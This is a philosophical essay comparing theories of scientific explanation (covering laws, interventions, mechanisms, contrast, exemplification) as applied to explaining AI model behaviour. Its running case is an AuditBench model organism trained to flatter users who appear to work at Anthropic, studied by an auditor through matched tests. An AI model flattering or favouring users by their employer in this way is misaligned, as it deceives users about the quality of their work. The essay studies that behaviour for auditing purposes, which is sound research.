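Hempel and Oppenheim also thought that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. In their view, an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it beforehand could have predicted the event. Anyone who agrees has a good reason to insist that explanations predict held-out cases.

The economist W. S. Jevons wrote that pointing out a resemblance can be enough to explain something, as when astronomers show that shooting stars are pieces of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that this doesn't explain the streak of light unless one also assumes laws about how friction produces heat and light. The designer's prototype doesn't include a law either. A user who concludes that the model flatters everyone from Anthropic has supplied the law himself, and he could just as easily have supplied a false one, such as that the model flatters everyone who writes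 about AI safety.

The engineer's training example supplies one condition but no law, like the remark that a car overturned because a tyre burst. Training is a fixed procedure, so in principle she could complete the deduction by calculating the finished model and its reply from all the data, their order, the starting parameters and any random choices. But nobody could follow the calculation, and her example would be a tiny part of it.

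In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers already know all of a network's weights and arithmetic, and can compute its output for any input, without understanding why it behaves as it does. This is awkward for the covering-law account, which treats explanation as deduction from laws, because a deduction that nobody can follow seems to explain very little.

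The best-known objection is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow 17.3 metres long. One can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The auditor's regularity also allows deductions in both directions. Because the model praises work excessively only when the user seems to work at Anthropic, she can deduce from the praise what the user must have implied about his job, but the praise doesn't explain why he implied it.

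Regularities with exceptions are harder to account for. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, added an inductive kind of explanation, in which the premises make the event highly probable instead of certain. The bank's chatbot failed on 46 per cent of messages with a claim of expertise and 4 per cent of those without. Because 46 per cent is not a high probability, the claim would not explain any of the failures on Hempel's account, which seems wrong. Wesley Salmon proposed that an explanatory factor only has to change the event's probability. In its simplest form, this proposal counts far too many factors as explanatory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of shark attacks, which would explain ice-cream sales because both are more common in hot weather.

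### What would have happened otherwise

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward solves the flagpole problem by asking what would happen if someone intervened. An intervention changes one factor without affecting the result in any other way. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole's height. For Woodward, explaining something means answering what-if questions like these.

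*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) illustrates the idea with a girl, Anna, whose balloon pops after she heats it with a hair dryer. The gas law shows how the volume depends on the temperature. At constant pressure, heating three litres of gas from 300 to 330 kelvin expands it to 3.3 litres. The law explains the pop because it supports the claim that Anna could have saved her balloon by heating it less.

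Matched pairs provide the same kind of information. If the user had submitted the same plan but named a different company, the model would have pointed out the flaw. The regularity only has to hold under some interventions, but it must involve a factor that affects the model's response. A phrase that most people from Anthropic happen to use might predict the praise without affecting it, as a barometer predicts storms without causing them.

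Exceptions are easier to handle on this account, but they still matter when explaining a single reply. Suppose the four bank messages that failed without the claim of expertise also failed with it, and that the chatbot would answer the same way every time. The claim then made the difference in 42 of the 46 failures. It doesn't explain the other four, although they also fit the auditor's regularity. To find out whether the claim made the difference in a given failure, she has to rerun that message without it.

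One cannot answer what-if questions by pointing to a similarity. The prototype and the user's conversation may share an employer, a topic and a tone, but neither shows which of these the model responded to. Counterfactual explanations do much better because they state what would have happened if the input had been different. This holds even if the changed answer would be a mistake, so Woodward's account does not depend on how one distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples.

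An engineer who cites an influential training example to explain a reply is making a claim about what the model would have replied if that conversation had not been in its training data. But the model learned the same habit from 3,000 conversations, so removing one would probably change nothing. The engineer would do better to cite all of them. Retraining the model without them is an intervention, whereas an influence score only estimates the effect of a very small intervention.

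### Explaining the regularity itself

Someone who accepts the auditor's answer may still want to know why the model has this habit. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. Many philosophers think explaining what a system does means describing its mechanism. For the flattering model, the description might begin with the user's remark about his job, continue with a feature the remark activates, and end with a component that makes criticism less likely.

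In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) calls a description that only maps inputs to outputs a "phenomenal model". Such a description can predict very well without explaining. People can predict the sunrise from the habits of a rooster, and Ptolemy's system of circles predicts where the planets will appear. In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley published equations for the electrical signal in the squid's giant nerve fibre, which can be used to derive many properties of nerve cells in other species. They insisted that they had not explained the signal, and Craver agrees, because the details of the underlying mechanism were missing. By this standard, the auditor has described the system's behaviour very precisely but has not yet explained it.

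Craver argues that knowing the mechanism behind a regularity is useful because it lets someone tell when the regularity will break down. He cites experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Povinelli gave chimpanzees a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven animals learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing this when Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless. The example is weaker than Craver suggests, because the chimpanzees' method still worked. But an auditor who knows only that the model flatters Anthropic's staff similarly can't say what it will do if the company changes its name.

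Information from inside a system doesn't automatically provide a better explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that blood flow in the brain increases during mental tasks, but this increase doesn't explain how people perform them. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a model flatters someone may play no part in causing the flattery. Researchers can test whether it does by switching the feature off and checking whether the flattery stops.

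Critics often accuse mechanists of denying that the gas law explains anything. Siegel and Craver reply that it depends on what the law is supposed to explain. The law explains why a particular balloon popped, but explaining why gases obey the law requires describing the behaviour of molecules. They also distinguish two ways to explain something that a system regularly does, such as how a kidney regulates the concentration of the blood. One can describe how kidneys evolved and develop, or how the parts of a kidney work together now.

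These distinctions resolve most of the conflict between the auditor and the engineer. The user's remark about his job explains the reply. The 3,000 conversations explain how the model acquired the habit, and an account of the network would explain how the habit works. The auditor has named a condition that the user can change. Her answer would be empty only if she had said that the model flattered him because it has a tendency to flatter, which is like saying that a sleeping pill works because of its power to induce sleep.

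### The reply from levels

Some philosophers think that mechanists ask for too much detail. Hilary Putnam gave the example of a board with a round hole one inch across and a square peg slightly less than an inch wide. The peg doesn't fit because both objects are rigid and its corners stick out too far. A calculation of how every particle moves would miss that the same explanation holds for wood and steel. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases like this, where different materials can have the same higher-level property.

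In AuditBench, one version of the flattering model learned from conversations and another from 40,000 invented documents, so the flattery may work differently inside each. The regularity the auditor describes holds for both versions, but an account of their internals might have to describe two unrelated processes.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) makes a similar point about a squirrel that finds its way to a bird feeder from many starting points. If the squirrel has a goal and a map of its surroundings, these explain every route it takes, whereas an explanation in terms of nerve cells would be different for each route. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, Weiskopf (2011) argues that psychological models of abilities such as recognising objects can meet the normal standards for explanation without being mechanistic.

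These arguments show that an explanation doesn't have to describe individual weights. They offer less support for describing only inputs and outputs, because a map in a squirrel's head is still an internal state. Internal differences can also matter later, as with the two banks' models, which gave the same outputs until one bank redesigned its form.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue for studying behaviour and mechanism together. Researchers need behavioural tests to establish what a mechanism has to explain, and how a system fails in unusual cases can rule out some candidate mechanisms. They also argue that no single level of analysis is uniquely mechanistic, and that the best level depends on whether the goal is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

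### "Why me and not her?"

A person who asks why something happened usually has an alternative in mind. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen used the question of why Adam ate the apple. It may mean why Adam ate it and not someone else, why he ate an apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of leaving it alone. Each version needs a different answer. The user's question is just as ambiguous:

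| What he may be asking | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Why did the model praise my plan, and not the same plan from my friend at another company? | The auditor's matched pairs |
| Why does this model flatter me when the model it was made from doesn't? | The training conversations, taken together |
| Why did it call my plan "brilliant" and not "excellent"? | None of the three answers |

Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that to explain why one thing happened and not another, one must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. In a well-known example, Jones develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis that few patients get. His syphilis explains why he has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, does not, but it doesn't explain why Jones has it and another syphilis patient doesn't. Likewise, a claim of expertise can explain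 why one message to the bank's chatbot failed and its matched partner passed, even though most messages with the claim also passed.

An example can therefore explain something to a particular person. If the user sees his friend's conversation, with the identical plan and an honest reply, he has his answer without hearing any general law. But this works only if the friend's conversation differs from his in just one relevant respect. If her plan was also shorter and had no flaw, he is left with three possible causes. The designer's prototype helps him even less, because it shows another case with the same outcome, and he asked about a difference.

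Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews research on how people explain things to one another. People ask contrastive questions, want one or two causes instead of a complete list, and expect the answer to suit what they already know. These findings are a good reason to offer examples, but they are evidence about what people look for in an explanation, and people can be satisfied with a false one.

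Van Fraassen went further and argued that context determines which facts are relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that, without some limit on relevance, anything could explain anything. An astrologer could explain a death by the position of the planets as long as the person asking regarded planets as relevant. Craver takes a middle position, in which context determines what someone is asking and how much detail is enough, but whether a fact is relevant to the question is objective.

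Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that a theory of explanation is thoroughly pragmatic only if some dependence on context remains after the context is fully stated. Once the user specifies that he is comparing himself with his friend, the auditor's answer is right or wrong for everyone, but whether the prototype helps him still depends on what he notices in it.

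### What a sample shows

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that a sample exemplifies a property only if it both has the property and refers to it. A tailor's swatch exemplifies its colour and weave, but not its size or zigzag edges, because it doesn't refer to those. His *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) describes a woman who asks for upholstery material exactly like the sample and receives several hundred small pieces with zigzag edges.

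Customers normally know how to read a swatch because shops follow a convention, but there is no such convention for prototypes. The designer's typical conversation has a certain length, a polite tone, a plan about AI safety and a user from Anthropic. Someone who doesn't know which of these features to attend to may learn nothing from the prototype, or the wrong thing. Pointing out the relevant part helps only if the designer knows what the model responds to. Hoffmann and colleagues' bird networks, for example, highlighted heads while relying partly on compression marks.

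A designer can also show several conversations that have only the employer in common, alongside a few in which only the employer has changed, but doing so almost repeats the audit.

Even a well-chosen sample may describe something without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species' appearance accurately without explaining anything biologists want to know. Catherine Elgin, who developed Goodman's idea in *True Enough* (2017), would probably object that this undervalues samples. She thinks exemplification is central to how science helps people understand things, because an experiment or a simplified model reveals a feature that is hard to see elsewhere. Both views can be right, since a sample can help someone grasp a property without giving its cause.

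### Understanding from something not quite true

If understanding is the goal, an explanation may not have to be strictly true. Andrés Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that demanding truth sets an impossible standard for many machine-learning models, and that researchers should instead ask what helps particular people understand a model. He still criticises approaches that judge explanations purely by how well they work for users. In his view, people need a simpler model that approximates the original, so a prototype alone would not be enough.

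Will Fleisher defends approximations in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics say that a simple model fitted to a complicated one merely rationalises the complicated model's decisions, because the two work differently. Fleisher answers that scientists routinely use simplifications like this. The ideal gas law helps people understand gases even though it falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. The statement that the model flatters people only if they seem to work at Anthropic may be a similar idealisation, since it probably has exceptions. But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, for instance at high pressure, whereas someone given a simplified account of a neural network often does not know where it stops being accurate.

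Understanding a model is different from understanding the world through it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that the second kind of understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, not by the model's complexity. Suppose an auditor establishes that a bank's loan model favours people with pets. She has explained the bank's decisions, but to explain why people repay loans she would need evidence from borrowers.

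Räz and Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2024) that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding. They say that explaining a phenomenon with a network also requires understanding the network. The flattering model doesn't raise this problem, because the user wants to understand the model itself.

Examples may also be useful before anyone has an explanation. Zednik and Boelsen, in *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describe how researchers use explanation methods to describe a phenomenon more precisely, find possible causes worth investigating, and generate possible explanations. Much of the work done with prototypes and red teaming serves these purposes. An odd cluster of failures can be useful to an auditor even if her first idea about it is wrong.

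Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show how something could happen, from how-actually explanations, which show how it did happen. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In the model, two kinds of token move around a grid until, say, a third of their neighbours are of their own kind, and separate districts form. This undermines the belief that only strong prejudice could segregate a city, though it doesn't show how any real city became segregated.

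Model organisms have a similar role. The flattering model shows that training on 3,000 conversations is enough to produce hidden favouritism. If a commercial model turned out to flatter its maker's staff, similar training would be one possible explanation, but somebody would still have to check the training data.

### Whether testing is enough

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether anyone needs these explanations. She argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She adds that people usually want an interpretation as a means to another end, such as justifying belief in the output or avoiding discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve that end. For example, a company that wants to know whether its model favours certain users can test it on matched messages, retrain it and test it again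 without understanding how the network works.

Krishnan's advice to start from the purpose is sound, and AuditBench's results partly support it, since most internal tools gave the investigator little help. One objection, though, is that her alternative may itself be an explanation. On Woodward's account, a matched test explains a model's reply by showing which factor changes it, so she has argued only against explanations of the network's internals.

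A mechanist would add that testing justifies confidence in a model only in situations like those tested. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model known only by its outputs to an oracle, which people can trust for its track record but not for its reasons.

The remaining reply concerns the people affected. The EU's highest court held that the customer who was refused a phone contract had a right to know how the company had used her data. She could not have learned this from low error rates across all customers. Krishnan could answer that informing her is one more purpose, and that a counterfactual explanation would often serve it.

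### Four marks of a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four properties that its explanations must have. The table applies them to the auditor's regularity.

| Mark | What it requires | The auditor's regularity |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation concerns the network itself, not the software around it, such as tools or the procedure for choosing each word | Often lacks it, because auditors usually test a complete chat system |
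| Ontic | It refers to real entities within the model | Lacks it, because the user's remark is real but lies outside the network |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a continuous chain of causes, step by step | Lacks it, because everything between the message and the reply is missing |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that a test could refute | Has it |

Their examples show that an explanation can meet either of the middle two criteria without meeting the other. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen" goes step by step but relies on a substance that doesn't exist. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but leaves out the steps. An explanation that cites a law can also leave them out. Saying that a metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated is not mechanistic in their sense, but describing how its atoms vibrate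 more and move apart is.

An auditor can fix the first problem with her explanation by testing the network's raw output probabilities, but more such tests won't reveal the network's internal steps. A prototype for an ordinary model is a worse explanation than the regularity she found, because it predicts nothing until someone says what it represents. But in Chen and colleagues' bird network, the prototypes are real parts of the model because the computation uses them. An influence score makes a prediction about retraining but doesn't describe the network's present computation.

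Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if the internal activity it predicts at each layer closely matches the model's actual activity. Even a perfect audit could achieve only behavioural faithfulness.

The demand for an unbroken causal chain comes from Salmon's older theory and is stricter than many mechanists would accept. According to Siegel and Craver, more recent mechanists follow Woodward, for whom a cause is something that makes a difference, so even an omission can count. Craver places accounts of mechanisms on a scale from rough sketches to complete descriptions, and doubts that many complete ones exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present their criteria as the boundary of a research field and do not claim that work outside it is useless, so an audit that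 fails to meet them may still explain something.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each trained network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a case in which two teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, and both looked valid. One team may have been wrong, or the question may have no single answer.

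### Verdicts on the three answers

The auditor has the best claim to have explained the user's reply, because she identified a cause and tested it. Even a strict mechanist such as Craver can accept her explanation, provided she doesn't claim to have explained the habit itself. The 3,000 conversations together explain where the habit came from, but the engineer's single conversation explains little. The designer's prototype illustrates a pattern, but it doesn't explain the reply on any account that requires a cause. It becomes part of an explanation when somebody adds the property that matters or a contrasting case.

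| Account | Tested regularity | Prototype | Influential training example | Real disagreement or different questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering laws | Explains the reply if exceptions are rare | Only with a law that the viewer supplies | One condition among very many | Real: is it enough to deduce an event? |
| Interventions | Explains the reply if the factor made the difference | No | Yes, if retraining without it changes the reply | Real, against covering laws |
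| Mechanisms | Explains the reply but not the habit | No | Helps explain the habit's origin, not how it works | Mostly different questions; how much internal detail is needed remains in dispute |
| Contrast and context | Explains "why me and not her?" | Only beside a case that differs | Helps explain "why this model and not the original?" | Different questions, except over whether relevance depends on who asks |
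| Exemplification | Names the property directly | Shows the property to a viewer who knows which one to look for | The same as for a prototype | Different questions: how examples inform people, and what causes a reply |
| Understanding | Yes, even as an approximation, if its limits are known | Some, and a starting point for research | Some, about the habit's origin | Real: can something untrue explain? |
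| Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four marks | Testable, but without internal steps | Usually lacks the internal steps and a testable prediction | Testable by retraining, but without internal steps | Different questions about the reply; a real dispute about whether a network has one true description |
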